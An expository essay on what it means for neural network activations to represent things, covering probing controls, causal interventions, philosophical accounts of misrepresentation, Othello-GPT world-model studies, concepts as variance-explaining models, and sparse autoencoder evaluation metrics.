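Probes measure correlation, so they have the same weakness. Barez and colleagues place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued what they could extract from a layer, from syntactic categories to sentence length. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of this success came from the probes themselves. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "ran" always 2, and trains the same probe to predict the labels. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so its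 high score is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. If a simpler probe scores 96 and 70, its selectivity is 26 points and its result is much better evidence.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective, so it was no longer clear which layer represented parts of speech better.

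A selective probe can still pick up information that the network ignores. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a property such as verb tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property anyway. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a language model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. The damage did not correlate with how well an ordinary probe could detect the property. Controls such as random labels, an untrained network, a probe on the raw input and whole groups of cases held out of training help to establish that a correlation is real and belongs to the network, but only an intervention like that of Elazar and colleagues gives evidence about whether the network uses the information.

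Even a perfect correlation does not settle what a state represents. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms that shift what she sees to one side. At first she reaches to the left for an object that is to her right. Yet her visual states carry as much information about the object as those of a person without prisms, because a fixed shift loses no information. If representing were only carrying information, we would have no basis for saying she misrepresents where the object is. The paper also discusses cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Neuroscientists usually call them edge detectors, but this pattern could come from a shadow or a painted stripe as easily as from the edge of an object, and the cells carry some information about each.

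Philosophers often discuss this problem using the example of a detector that fires for horses and also for cows at night, because the two look alike in the dark. We want to say that the detector represents horses and is mistaken when it fires for a cow. But we then have to explain why it doesn't represent "horse or cow at night", in which case firing for the cow would be correct.

Suppose the system sees 100 animals: 50 horses, 45 cows by day and 5 cows at night. The detector fires for the horses and the night cows, 55 animals in all. Its mutual information with "horse" is the uncertainty about whether an animal is a horse, minus the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the detector fired. The initial uncertainty is 1 bit, because half the animals are horses. Among the 55 animals for which it fired, 50 are horses, which leaves 0.44 bits. Among the other 45 none are, which leaves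 0. The mutual information is therefore

1 − 0.55 × 0.44 ≈ 0.76 bits.

The detector shares 0.99 bits of information with "horse or cow at night", because it fires in exactly those cases. If a state represents whatever it shares the most information with, then this detector represents the disjunction. This holds whatever numbers we choose, because nothing can share more information with a detector than the set of cases in which it fires. On this kind of account, every error counts as a correct report of something more complicated.

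Interpretability researchers can explain an apparently messy feature in two ways. A direction that responds to horses and a few cows may represent several things, or it may represent only horses and sometimes activate in error. The list of inputs that activate it would be the same in either case.

### Causal use

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a system's activations represent a property Z of its inputs, such as each word's part of speech. The activations must carry information about Z, the system must use that information to perform its task, and an activation must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent Z. Harding treats these criteria as components that different theories can adapt, not as a definition.

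In one of her examples, which is imaginary but realistic, a language model trained to judge grammar rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state of the model stands for parts of speech and is wrong in this case. To check it, the researcher can first remove the information about parts of speech, as in the Tuesday example, leave the rest of the activation alone, and see whether the model gets worse at judging grammar. She can then change the reading at "waltzes" from verb to noun. If the model now accepts the sentence, she has good evidence that the wrong reading caused the rejection.

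It is hard to remove one property from an activation without changing the rest. Nouns tend to occur in different positions from verbs and next to different words, so an edit that removes information about parts of speech can also remove some information about position and neighboring words. The edited activation may also be one that no sentence would produce, so we may learn little about how the later layers normally work from what they do with it.

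*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task. The same activations could represent parts of speech when the model judges grammar but not when it translates, and the paper argues that claims tied to a task explain less because they are less general. However, a model always uses a representation for some task. If editing one direction changes the model's behaviour on twenty tasks, researchers can report that the representation is general, having discovered this rather than assumed it.

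Interventions are much better than correlations at ruling out information that the network doesn't use, but they don't settle whether a detector represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night". Silencing the detector might well make the network worse at naming animals. That would show that the network uses the detector, but not which of the two it represents. Harding says that a representation is incorrect when it leads later layers to process an input as if the input had a label it lacks. By that standard, responding to a cow at night is an error if the label is "horse" but not if it is "horse or cow at night", so we still need a reason to prefer one label.

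### What a state was selected for

Many philosophers explain what an internal state represents by its function. The heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to. On the account that Ruth Millikan did most to develop, this function comes from history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Those hearts also thumped, but thumping isn't their function because it doesn't help explain why hearts survived. An internal state could have the function of indicating horses in the same way, and misrepresentation would be one kind of malfunction.

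*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts a rock with a thermometer. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer is there to indicate it, so only its reading can be wrong.

For neural networks, training plays the role of natural selection. Harding draws on Nicholas Shea's theory, in which the relevant functions are robust behaviours that selection or learning has stabilised, and notes that these are easier to specify for artificial networks than for animals because engineers write down the objective. If the training pictures included night cows labelled "cow", the detector's firing for them tended to increase the loss, so training pushed that response down. On the functional account, any response that remains is clearly an error, because it fails by the standard that shaped the detector. Researchers could inspect the training data to check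 whether it included such pictures.

If the training data contained no cows seen at night, training did not push the detector's response to them either way. The first one shown to the network after training activates the detector as a side effect of the detector's usefulness for horses, but any particular horse activates it for much the same reason. Harding notes that functional theories disagree about whether a failure in unfamiliar surroundings counts as misrepresentation. Under one proposal, a response is an error if later selection would remove it, as when a friend points out the horns and the observer learns to tell cows from horses. But then what the detector represents now depends on what happens later, and a network whose training has ended may undergo no later selection.

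Training also probably doesn't give a function to each part of a network. Suppose one unit fires for horses and night cows, and another fires for night cows and submarines. If only the first fires, the animal is a horse, and if both fire, it's a cow at night. Because the network recognises everything correctly this way, training doesn't push either unit to respond to only one kind of thing. The first unit's response to a night cow helps the network identify it, so we can't tell whether that response is an error until we know how later layers combine the two units.

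Language models raise a further difficulty, because their initial training rewards them for predicting text. When a model continues a flat-earther's forum post with the claim that the earth is flat, it does what this training selected for, so it seems to misrepresent the earth only by our standard. Further training on accurate answers may give the model a second function, answering accurately, which the claim fails to fulfill. Harding acknowledges that training in several stages with different objectives makes it harder to decide which function matters.

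### Errors as failed predictions

Another reply to the puzzle is that "horse" and "horse or cow at night" differ only in the predictions they support, so once we know everything the system expects when the detector fires, no further question remains about what the detector means. These expectations might include what a torch would reveal or whether the animal will eat a carrot. If the system confidently expects a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the system was wrong. If it considers a brown coat and a black-and-white one equally likely, "horse or cow at night" describes its state accurately and it has made no mistake.

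This is a good approach in practice because it needs no history and an experiment can settle the dispute. Some image networks turn noisy pictures into clear ones. We could give such a network a dark, noisy picture of a cow and see whether it draws a mane. The reply also handles the two units above, because we look at what the network predicts from both together.

This view does make error a matter of degree. Our detector fired for 55 animals, of which 50 were horses and five were cows. A system that assigns a 91 per cent probability to "horse" each time the detector fires is right on average, while one that assigns 99.9 per cent is badly overconfident. But no single cow proves either system wrong. Someone who bets on a horse at those odds and sees a cow has been unlucky, so we still haven't explained how she could be mistaken.

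A more serious problem is that an expectation is itself an internal state. If we say that the system expects a horse, we can ask the same question of that state: is it about horses, or about horses and night cows? The questions stop only where we can compare an output directly with data, such as the pixels of a picture or the next word of a text. The reply therefore clearly explains how a language model can be wrong about the next word. It explains less clearly how the model could be wrong about the earth, since a model that predicts the flat-earther's sentence has predicted correctly.

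A defender can accept this and use Santa Claus as an example. Santa does not exist, so someone who thinks he is green and hates fun is wrong because she will make bad predictions about what other people say. But a child who believes in Santa may predict every story and song correctly and still be wrong about who fills the stocking. To catch her mistake, we have to include predictions she never tests, such as what she would see if she stayed awake. For a language model, we would similarly look at its predictions over many kinds of text, including astronomers' notes as well as flat-earth forum posts. A model that predicts both correctly has some state that distinguishes what flat-earthers write from what astronomers observe, but that alone does not make either view the model's own opinion.

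The puzzle also combines the question of what a state is about with the question of how it classifies that thing. When someone mistakes a cow for a horse, her thought is about the cow because that is the animal she is attending to, even though she classifies it as a horse. Position can play a similar role in a network. An activation at one patch of an image is tied to whatever is in that patch, whether or not the rest of its content is correct.

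### A map of London made by accident

Imagine that a bottle of ink spills and the stain dries into a perfect street map of London. Does it represent London?

A stain might happen to match the layout of London well enough to help people find their way. On one view, it obviously doesn't represent London, because nobody intended it to, just as a cloud shaped like a whale doesn't represent a whale. On a rival view, clear cases of representation have three properties. A map's features correspond to features of the city, a process such as surveying tends to make them correspond, and the map helps people find their way. The stain has the first and third properties but not the second, so it is a borderline case of representation, as a virus is a borderline case of life, and there is little point in arguing about what to call it.

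Defenders of the stricter view reply that a case is borderline when a vague word partly applies, but here something essential is missing. They add that the other two features aren't necessary. A man giving directions can use his fist to stand for a petrol station, which it doesn't resemble, and an encrypted diary is about its author's life even though almost nobody can use it.

The accounts we have considered disagree about whether the stain represents London. It shares London's structure, since distances on the paper match distances on the ground. But it has no function, and it does not depend on London in any way. The stain would have been the same if the city's streets had been different.

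How a map or an internal state came about also affects whether we can trust it in cases we haven't checked. Suppose you find that the map matches every street north of the Thames. You can reasonably trust the southern half if a surveyor drew the map, but not if you know the map was an accident. Similarly, a researcher who finds a latitude direction in a trained network can expect it to work for cities she hasn't tried, because training also pushed the network to predict text about those cities. She could also find a direction that sorts ten cities in a network with random weights, but it would probably fail on others.

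A state's history can't be all that determines what it represents, though. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, the copy would answer every question as the original does, by the same steps. If only the original represents anything, then its representations don't explain how it produces its answers, because the copy produces the same answers without representing anything. Researchers who want representations to explain behaviour have to rely on what a state does, and use its history mainly as evidence that it will keep doing it.

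According to pragmatists, if a traveller uses the stained paper to find her way to Paddington, her use makes the stain a map. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, gives the example of someone who uses a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities lie. It would be silly to ask whether the pepper mill really represents Kaunas apart from any use, since it does at this table but doesn't at most others.

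Pesonen's view comes from the philosophy of scientific models. The Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey came from chemistry and mechanics and were later used in economics, so the equations alone don't determine what they are about. Such models are also literally false of what they describe, because scientists simplify them on purpose. Pesonen concludes that we should always ask whether a model supports the inferences a user needs for some purpose, and that accuracy matters when the purpose requires it. He says that a mental model likewise represents the aspects of a situation that matter for a task to the extent that it lets the agent draw useful conclusions about them.

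A scientist can declare what her model represents, but mental models must get their subject matter some other way, because making a declaration already requires a mind that represents things. Pesonen recognizes this and proposes that an agent acquires a model by pursuing goals in an environment, and that the model is about the environment it helps the agent deal with. He illustrates this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take.

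This works best for something like the Sokoban agent, which acts and has a task. It is harder to apply to a language model that has only predicted text, because it is unclear what its purpose would be apart from prediction. If we count the researcher as the user, almost any feature can represent almost anything, provided that it helps her draw conclusions. That describes fairly well what she does when she labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" and uses the label to predict what will happen if she amplifies it. But the label is then part of her map of the network, which is different from any map the network may have of San Francisco. We also have to fix a purpose before we can judge whether the horse detector is useful. At night, it fails for someone choosing a horse to ride but works well for someone who wants to avoid walking into large animals.

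### Othello-GPT

Researchers have run several of these tests on a small language model that plays Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a line of one player's discs changes colour when the other traps it between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on lists of moves from randomly generated games, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games does not explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 per cent for a model whose training data left out about a quarter of all possible games.

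Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe read one square differently, for example white instead of black, and then let the model continue. They compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit, because the model was still predicting for the original board, and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, so the model can't have been relying on similar games from its training data.

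*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why only the more flexible probes had succeeded. The original probes labelled discs by colour, but the model organises them by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were over 99 per cent accurate, and adding a vector to the activations was enough to edit the model's representation of the board.

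A little arithmetic shows why colour was hard to read. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then

colour = m × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Among the discs with m = 1, half are black and half are white if each player moves equally often, and the same holds for m = −1. No weighted sum of m and t can therefore predict colour better than guessing, although each is perfectly readable on its own. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The early success with colour was thus partly the probe's work, which is the danger that control tasks were meant to expose.

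Recoding the labels also illustrates the reply to Newman. Some arrangement of the activations matches the colours on the board, but the network uses the relation "belongs to the player about to move", which determines which moves are legal, whoever is playing black.

By Harding's criteria, the evidence that the model represents the board is strong. Its activations carry far more information about the board than an untrained network's, and the model uses that information to choose moves. Misrepresentation is also possible, because each edit produced an activation that did not match the actual game and led the model to act as if a disc had changed sides. A harder test would start from the model's own rare illegal moves. If the probe showed a wrong square before such a move, and correcting that square in the activations led the model to choose a legal move instead, the misrepresentation would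 explain the failure, as it was supposed to in the waltz example.

Later work has questioned what sort of representation this is. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) found that the model seems to compute the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares, rather than with one general procedure for flipping discs. This could affect how well the rules work in unusual positions, but it doesn't invalidate the intervention results, because an internal state computed by many local rules can still represent the board.

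The problem of the horse and the night cow also arises for Othello models, because two boards can differ in a few squares and allow exactly the same next moves. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, retrained an Othello model to output the whole board, it sometimes got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Such a model may represent something closer to "a board that allows these moves" than the board itself. Edits that change the legal moves can't be used to tell which description is right. A better test would be to change a square that doesn't affect the next move but matters several moves later, and see whether the model's later predictions change accordingly.

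Othello is also an unusually easy case because the list of moves completely determines the board. A model that correctly tracks what the moves imply is therefore also right about the game. A language model trained on what people write about rivers and villages could be right about the text and still wrong about the places themselves.

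## A concept as a model that explains variance in data

If an error is a failed prediction, a concept can naturally be defined by how much it improves predictions. On this proposal, having a concept means having a small model that reduces the unexplained variance in the data it is applied to. For example, a botanist who can tell two species apart by their leaves can predict a flower's petal length better than someone who knows only the average for all flowers.

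This proposal is reconstructed from several authors' work on clustering and essays on categories. In 1985, Gluck and Corter introduced "category utility", a measure of how good a set of categories is. It is roughly how many more of a thing's properties you would guess correctly, on average, if you knew its category. *Reinterpreting the Category Utility Function* (Mirkin, 2001) showed that this score can be read as the variance in the data that a clustering explains.

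A single yes-or-no property shows why the two measures agree. Suppose half the animals in a collection are birds and half of all the animals can fly. If we write 1 for "flies" and 0 for "doesn't", the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and someone who guesses "flies" at random half the time is right half the time. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the birds fly and 10 per cent of the other animals do. Within each group the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and someone who guesses in proportion to these frequencies is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The concept of a bird has lowered the variance by 0.16 and raised the rate of correct guesses by 0.32, and the rise is twice the reduction whatever the frequencies are.

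### Splitting the variance

The variance of a quantity X is its average squared distance from its mean. If C is the group each case belongs to, the variance splits into two parts:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | C)] + Var(E[X | C]).

E stands for an average. The first term on the right is the average variance within the groups, which remains even when we know which group a data point belongs to. The second term is the variance of the group means, which the grouping explains.

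Suppose two species are equally common, with mean petal lengths of 2 and 6 centimetres and a variance of 1 within each species. The overall mean is 4 and each species' mean is 2 away from it, so the variance between the means is 2² = 4. The total variance is 1 + 4 = 5, and the species concept explains 4 of that, or 80 per cent.

More generally, a model explains the share

R² = 1 − (average squared error of its predictions) / (total variance).

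A beginner who expects lengths of 3 and 5 has an average squared error of 2 and explains 60 per cent of the variance. Someone who mixes up the two species has an average squared error of 17, which gives an R² of −2.4, and would do better with no concept at all. The botanist also needs to tell the species apart by something other than their petals. If she sorts the flowers by petal length, the grouping still lowers the variance, but it predicts nothing she hasn't already measured.

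The model has to be small because a list of every flower's petal length would leave no variance unexplained and be useless for the next flower. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, put a price on size. They score a way of grouping items by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from the group mean),

where lower is better. I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is, so finer groupings cost more. The constant β sets how many bits a unit of squared error is worth.

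We can try this on an example from Zack Davis's essay *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, in which a number from 1 to 8 is drawn at random. With β = 1, the scores are as follows.

| Grouping | Bits | Squared error left | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Even and odd | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1–4 and 5–8 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Four neighbouring pairs | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
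| Each number alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Dividing the numbers into even and odd is worse than not dividing them at all. Dividing them into two halves is as good as dividing them into four pairs, but the pairs are better if β is doubled, and the halves are better if β is reduced by half. The best number of concepts therefore depends on the weight given to accuracy as well as on the data.

### Scales and surprise

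A concept can also be a matter of degree, as with intelligence or size. *Factor analysis* is the standard method for such cases, and *Factor analysis through the lens of prediction* (2026) presents it as a way to predict a person's many responses from a few latent variables. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single "general factor" lies behind cognitive ability. With one factor, the model is

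xᵢ = wᵢ f + eᵢ.

Here xᵢ is a person's score on test i, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The factor f is the person's unobserved ability, also with variance 1. The weight wᵢ is how strongly test i depends on that ability, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the score. The factor explains a share wᵢ² of the variance in test i, so if the weights on three tests are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, it explains 81, 64 and 36 per cent. If the remainders eᵢ are independent, the first two tests have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so a good score on one is a reason to expect a good score on the other.

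Principal components analysis, a closely related method, finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and summarises each case by its position along them (Shalizi, 2016, *Factor Models*). Suppose height and arm span, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.8. The direction in which both increase together has a variance of 1.8, out of a total of 2, so one number for "body size" explains 90 per cent of the variance in the two measurements.

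Principal component analysis is purely algebraic, whereas factor analysis assumes that unobserved variables underlie the scores. But a general factor is weaker evidence of a single underlying ability than it seems. According to *Factor Models in Statistics*, when all the tests correlate positively, we can always choose the factors in a factor model so that the one explaining the most variance correlates positively with every test.

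Variance requires a notion of distance, and many data, such as words, have no obvious one. For these we can measure surprise instead. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so if the numbers from 1 to 8 are equally likely, each has a surprise of 3 bits. A concept's contribution is the average amount by which it lowers the surprise, which is the mutual information between the concept and the data. By this measure, "even or odd" and "1–4 or 5–8" are equally good, since each leaves four equally likely numbers and a surprise of 2 bits. They differed in squared error because squared error is smaller when a prediction is closer to the actual number.

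Once we have chosen what to predict and how to measure closeness, the data determine which categories predict best. Someone might still object that a suitable distance can make almost any category look good, and Davis accepts that the choice of distance can reflect what we care about. For example, we group cyanide and hemlock as poisons because we care about human health, and a chemist without that concern would have little reason to group them.

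### Seen and unseen properties

In *Neural Categories* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a factory that sorts two kinds of object. A typical "blegg" is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. A typical "rube" is red, cube-shaped and smooth, doesn't glow and contains palladium. A worker who sees a blue, furred egg can predict that it will glow in the dark without turning off the light to check.

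Yudkowsky compares two networks that could make this prediction. One links every property directly to every other, which takes 10 links for five properties and N(N − 1)/2 for N. The other links each property to a central node for "blegg or rube", which takes only N links. Observed properties change the state of the central node, which changes the predictions for the unobserved properties.

Suppose half the objects are bleggs and, given an object's kind, each of its five properties independently has a 90 per cent chance of being typical of that kind. A blue object is then a blegg with probability 0.9 and contains vanadium with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it is also furred and egg-shaped, it is almost certainly a blegg, and the probability that it contains vanadium rises to nearly 0.9.

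We can also measure how much the concept shortens a description of the objects. Each object takes 5 bits if we describe its properties one at a time. If we first state its kind, which takes 1 bit, each property takes only 0.47 bits more, so the total is about 3.35 bits. We also have to state the model once. If that takes 500 bits, the concept shortens the full description when there are more than about 300 objects. With this measure, called *description length*, we can state precisely the requirement that the model be small. It also shows why useful concepts tend to connect several properties. If colour were the only property, stating the kind first would increase the description from 1 bit per object to 1.47.

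Yudkowsky acknowledges that the central node can lose information. For example, sea-blue objects might never glow, although other bleggs do. A direct link between colour and glow could represent this, but a network that passes everything through "blegg or rube" would miss it. He thinks the loss is usually small, because we rarely meet an animal halfway between a cat and a dog.

Davis comes closest to stating the variance proposal outright. He says that categories correspond to probabilistic models that make predictions, and that a category's boundary is only a way of picturing such a model. His version of the factory example scores each object's blueness and egg shape on eight-point scales and records whether it contains vanadium. Listing a probability for every possible combination takes 128 numbers, whereas a model with the categories "blegg", "rube" and "other" needs 57. Learning an object's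 category lowers the expected squared error from 13.63 to 1.38, so the categories explain 90 per cent of the variance. A rival set with gerrymandered boundaries lowers the error only to 4.12, explaining 70 per cent. Redrawing a boundary therefore changes more than how we speak, because a listener who relies on the new category will make worse predictions.

Clusters are the simplest example of a concept that explains variance in data. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay on how to model the concepts of humans and other agents, treats nearly all concepts as latent variables in a model that compresses what an agent observes. You never observe balls in general, and you infer even a particular ball from patches of colour and the feel of it in your hand. The essay looks for extra conditions that make a latent variable usable as a concept, because compression alone is not enough. A zip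 file compresses a text very well, but nobody could think with its contents. The essay also notes that latent variables depend on the agent's environment. A language model has mostly observed text, so the variables that help it compress its data may not be the ones that would help an animal.

### What recommends the view

The proposal avoids the main problem with the classical theory, because the botanist needs only expectations that are more accurate than the overall average, not a definition of either species. Like prototype theory, it also accounts for typicality, since some members of a cluster lie closer to its centre than others.

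This definition also allows someone to have a concept partially. The beginner who expects petals of 3 and 5 centimetres has some grasp of the two species, and we can measure how much. We can test her on flowers she hasn't seen, which guards against memorisation. We can test a network in a similar way if we can get predictions from it.

Another attraction of this definition is that many learning systems are trained to do something very similar. If a network's loss is its average squared error, reducing the loss on a fixed dataset means explaining more of the data's variance. A language model's loss is the average negative log of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If "Tuesday" and "mardi" make similar continuations likely, a network that treats them alike can use what it learns from one to predict what follows the other. This is a reason to expect networks to learn concepts that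 nobody labelled, but only ones that help predict their training data.

People's perception also seems to reflect the information in their categories. *Mutual Information and Categorical Perception* (Feldman, 2021) describes how people become better at telling things apart near the boundary between two categories, generally along dimensions that are informative about which category a thing belongs to. This fits the proposal, but it could also fit other accounts of concepts.

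### Variance in what?

A claim that something "explains 90 per cent of the variance" is incomplete until we know which data it refers to. For a neural network, there are at least three possibilities: data from the world, the network's activations and its loss.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probe reached an R² of 0.91, which means it explained 91 per cent of the variance in the true coordinates of places, using a language model's activations. Latitude and longitude could still have explained very little of the variance in the activations themselves, because the activation at "Paris" may also carry information about France, fashion and the grammar of the sentence.

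Sparse autoencoders explain variance in the activations. An SAE reconstructs an activation h as b + Dz, and the standard version is trained to minimise the average of

‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. As before, D contains the dictionary's directions and z contains the amount of each, which is never negative in an SAE. The fixed offset vector b lets the dictionary describe departures from a typical activation. The second term penalizes the amounts, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The directions have a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the directions and shrinking the amounts, without changing the reconstruction.

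With b = 0, an SAE can reconstruct the earlier activation (3, 4, 1) as (3, 4, 0) by using an amount 5 of the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) for Tuesday. The squared error is 1 and the activation's squared length is 26, so this one entry accounts for 96 per cent of the squared length. With λ = 0.2 the penalty is also 1, for a total of 2. Reducing the amount to 4.9 lowers the total to 1.99, so the penalty makes the SAE understate how much of the direction is present. Adding an entry (0, 0, 1) to the dictionary could remove the remaining error, but using it lowers the total only if λ is below 2. Above that, the best reconstruction leaves out the third number, even if later layers depend on it.

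The SAE's objective includes no term for the world or for any human category, so Zhang and colleagues compare SAE neurons with human-defined sets instead of relying on reconstruction. The SAE is the researcher's map, and the network's activations are the territory. If having a concept means having a model that explains some data, a good SAE shows that the researcher has useful concepts for describing the network. Showing that the network has concepts for describing days requires a further argument.

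Even when the score measures variance in the activations, people calculate it in different ways. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, notes that some divide the total squared error by the total variance, while two widely used software packages calculate a ratio for each activation and then average the ratios. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, and another has a value of 1 for both. The SAE explains 89 per cent of the variance by the first method and 45 per cent by the second.

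Heimersheim also compared SAEs with K-means, an algorithm that divides data into K groups so that each point is close to its group's mean. He applied it to activations from two layers of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 or 16,384 groups, and replaced each activation with its group's mean. This explained between 72 and 87 per cent of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. He had once thought that the high scores of SAEs were solid evidence that activations are sums of a few features. But K-means assigns each activation to a single group instead of treating it as a sum of features, so models with different assumptions about activations can explain similar amounts of variance. He concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs, and thought the effect on the network's loss mattered more.

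To measure that effect, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions, run the remaining layers and see how much worse the network predicts. The result can differ greatly from the share of variance explained. Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 99 and 1, and the later layers use only the second. A model that keeps the first number and replaces the second with its mean explains 99 per cent of the variance but destroys all the information the later layers use. A model that does the reverse explains 1 per cent of the variance and leaves the output unchanged.

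Scores based on the loss can mislead too. A common one, "loss recovered", compares the increase in loss from using the SAE with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero. If a language model's loss is normally 2, rises to 3 with the SAE and to 13 with zeros, the SAE recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91 per cent. The score is this high only because zeroing the activation raises the loss so much. A rise from 2 to 3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third of the probability it gave before.

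A more informative measure is how much less training compute would have produced an equally poor model. A rough extrapolation from how loss falls with training compute suggests that, with an SAE from around 2024 inserted, a language model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. For OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE, which had a dictionary of 16 million entries, the figure was about a tenth. The same increase in loss is also more serious in a better model, because loss becomes harder to reduce as it falls. An SAE might still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as finding a feature to edit, even if it makes the network much worse at prediction overall.

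A similar gap appears between activations and the world. Shani and colleagues applied their score L to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model, from more than 40 language models. They used everyday words from classic psychology experiments on categories such as furniture and birds. K-means clusters of the embeddings matched human categories far better than chance, but they also scored better on L than the human categories did. The researchers took this as a sign that language models tend toward compression, while people keep richer and less efficient concepts.

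The comparison favours the models, however. The squared distances in L were between the models' own embeddings, and K-means chooses its groups to make those distances small. Human categories would probably score worse on L even if they were better at predicting what a chair or a robin is like. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's score on L and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so compact groups in the embeddings were not a sign of a more capable model.

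A reconstruction can lose a particular concept with only a small change in the average loss. Suppose only one token in 10,000 depends on knowing what day it is, and losing that knowledge raises the loss on that token by 3. The average loss then rises by only 0.0003, which is easy to miss. To test whether a reconstruction preserves the concept of Tuesday, a researcher should measure the loss on passages where the day matters.

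## Why explaining variance does not pick out a concept

A model can explain nearly all the variance in some data and still fail to capture a concept such as Tuesday. A deeper problem with defining a concept as a small model that explains variance is that very different models can explain the same amount. Four objections make this problem precise. They concern rotated axes, memorised data, rare properties and properties that matter only in combination.

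### Rotated axes

Suppose a weather station records temperature, a, and wind speed, b. Rescale each to have mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that they are independent. Now define two other quantities:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

On hot, windy days u is high, and on hot, still days v is high. Each has a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Temperature alone explains half of the total variance of 2, and so does u alone. Since u² + v² always equals a² + b², either pair explains all of the variance. The same holds for every other rotation, so infinitely many pairs of axes explain the variance equally well.

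We can't dismiss u and v as artificial either, because a "feels like" temperature is close to v and people find it useful for choosing a coat. Variance gives no reason to prefer either pair. Unequal variances would give us a reason, but only if the true directions were perpendicular, and a network with more features than dimensions can't make all its feature directions perpendicular.

One reply is that sparsity can distinguish the original axes from rotated ones. Suppose a and b are features in a network, and each independently has the value 1 in a tenth of passages and 0 in the rest. The standard SAE penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values along the axes. When only one feature is present, this sum is 1 with the original axes and 1/√2 + 1/√2 ≈ 1.41 with axes rotated by 45°. When both are present, the sums are 2 and 1.41. The average sum is 0.20 with the original axes and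 0.27 with the rotated ones, so the penalty selects the original pair.

The result reverses, however, if the two features usually occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. An SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly with a dictionary of six entries, one for each colour and shape, with two active at a time. It could also do so with nine entries, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions a and b, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is 2 with the first dictionary but only 1.41 with the second, whose entry for it lies along the rotated axis (a + b)/√2.

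To see whether real SAEs contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a first. The first had 49,152 entries and was trained on GPT-2, an early language model. The second had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The direction for "Einstein" was split into entries including those for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the matching whole from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and its training also rewarded sparsity. The experiment shows that many entries can be divided further, but it doesn't establish that the second SAE's entries are the basic ones.

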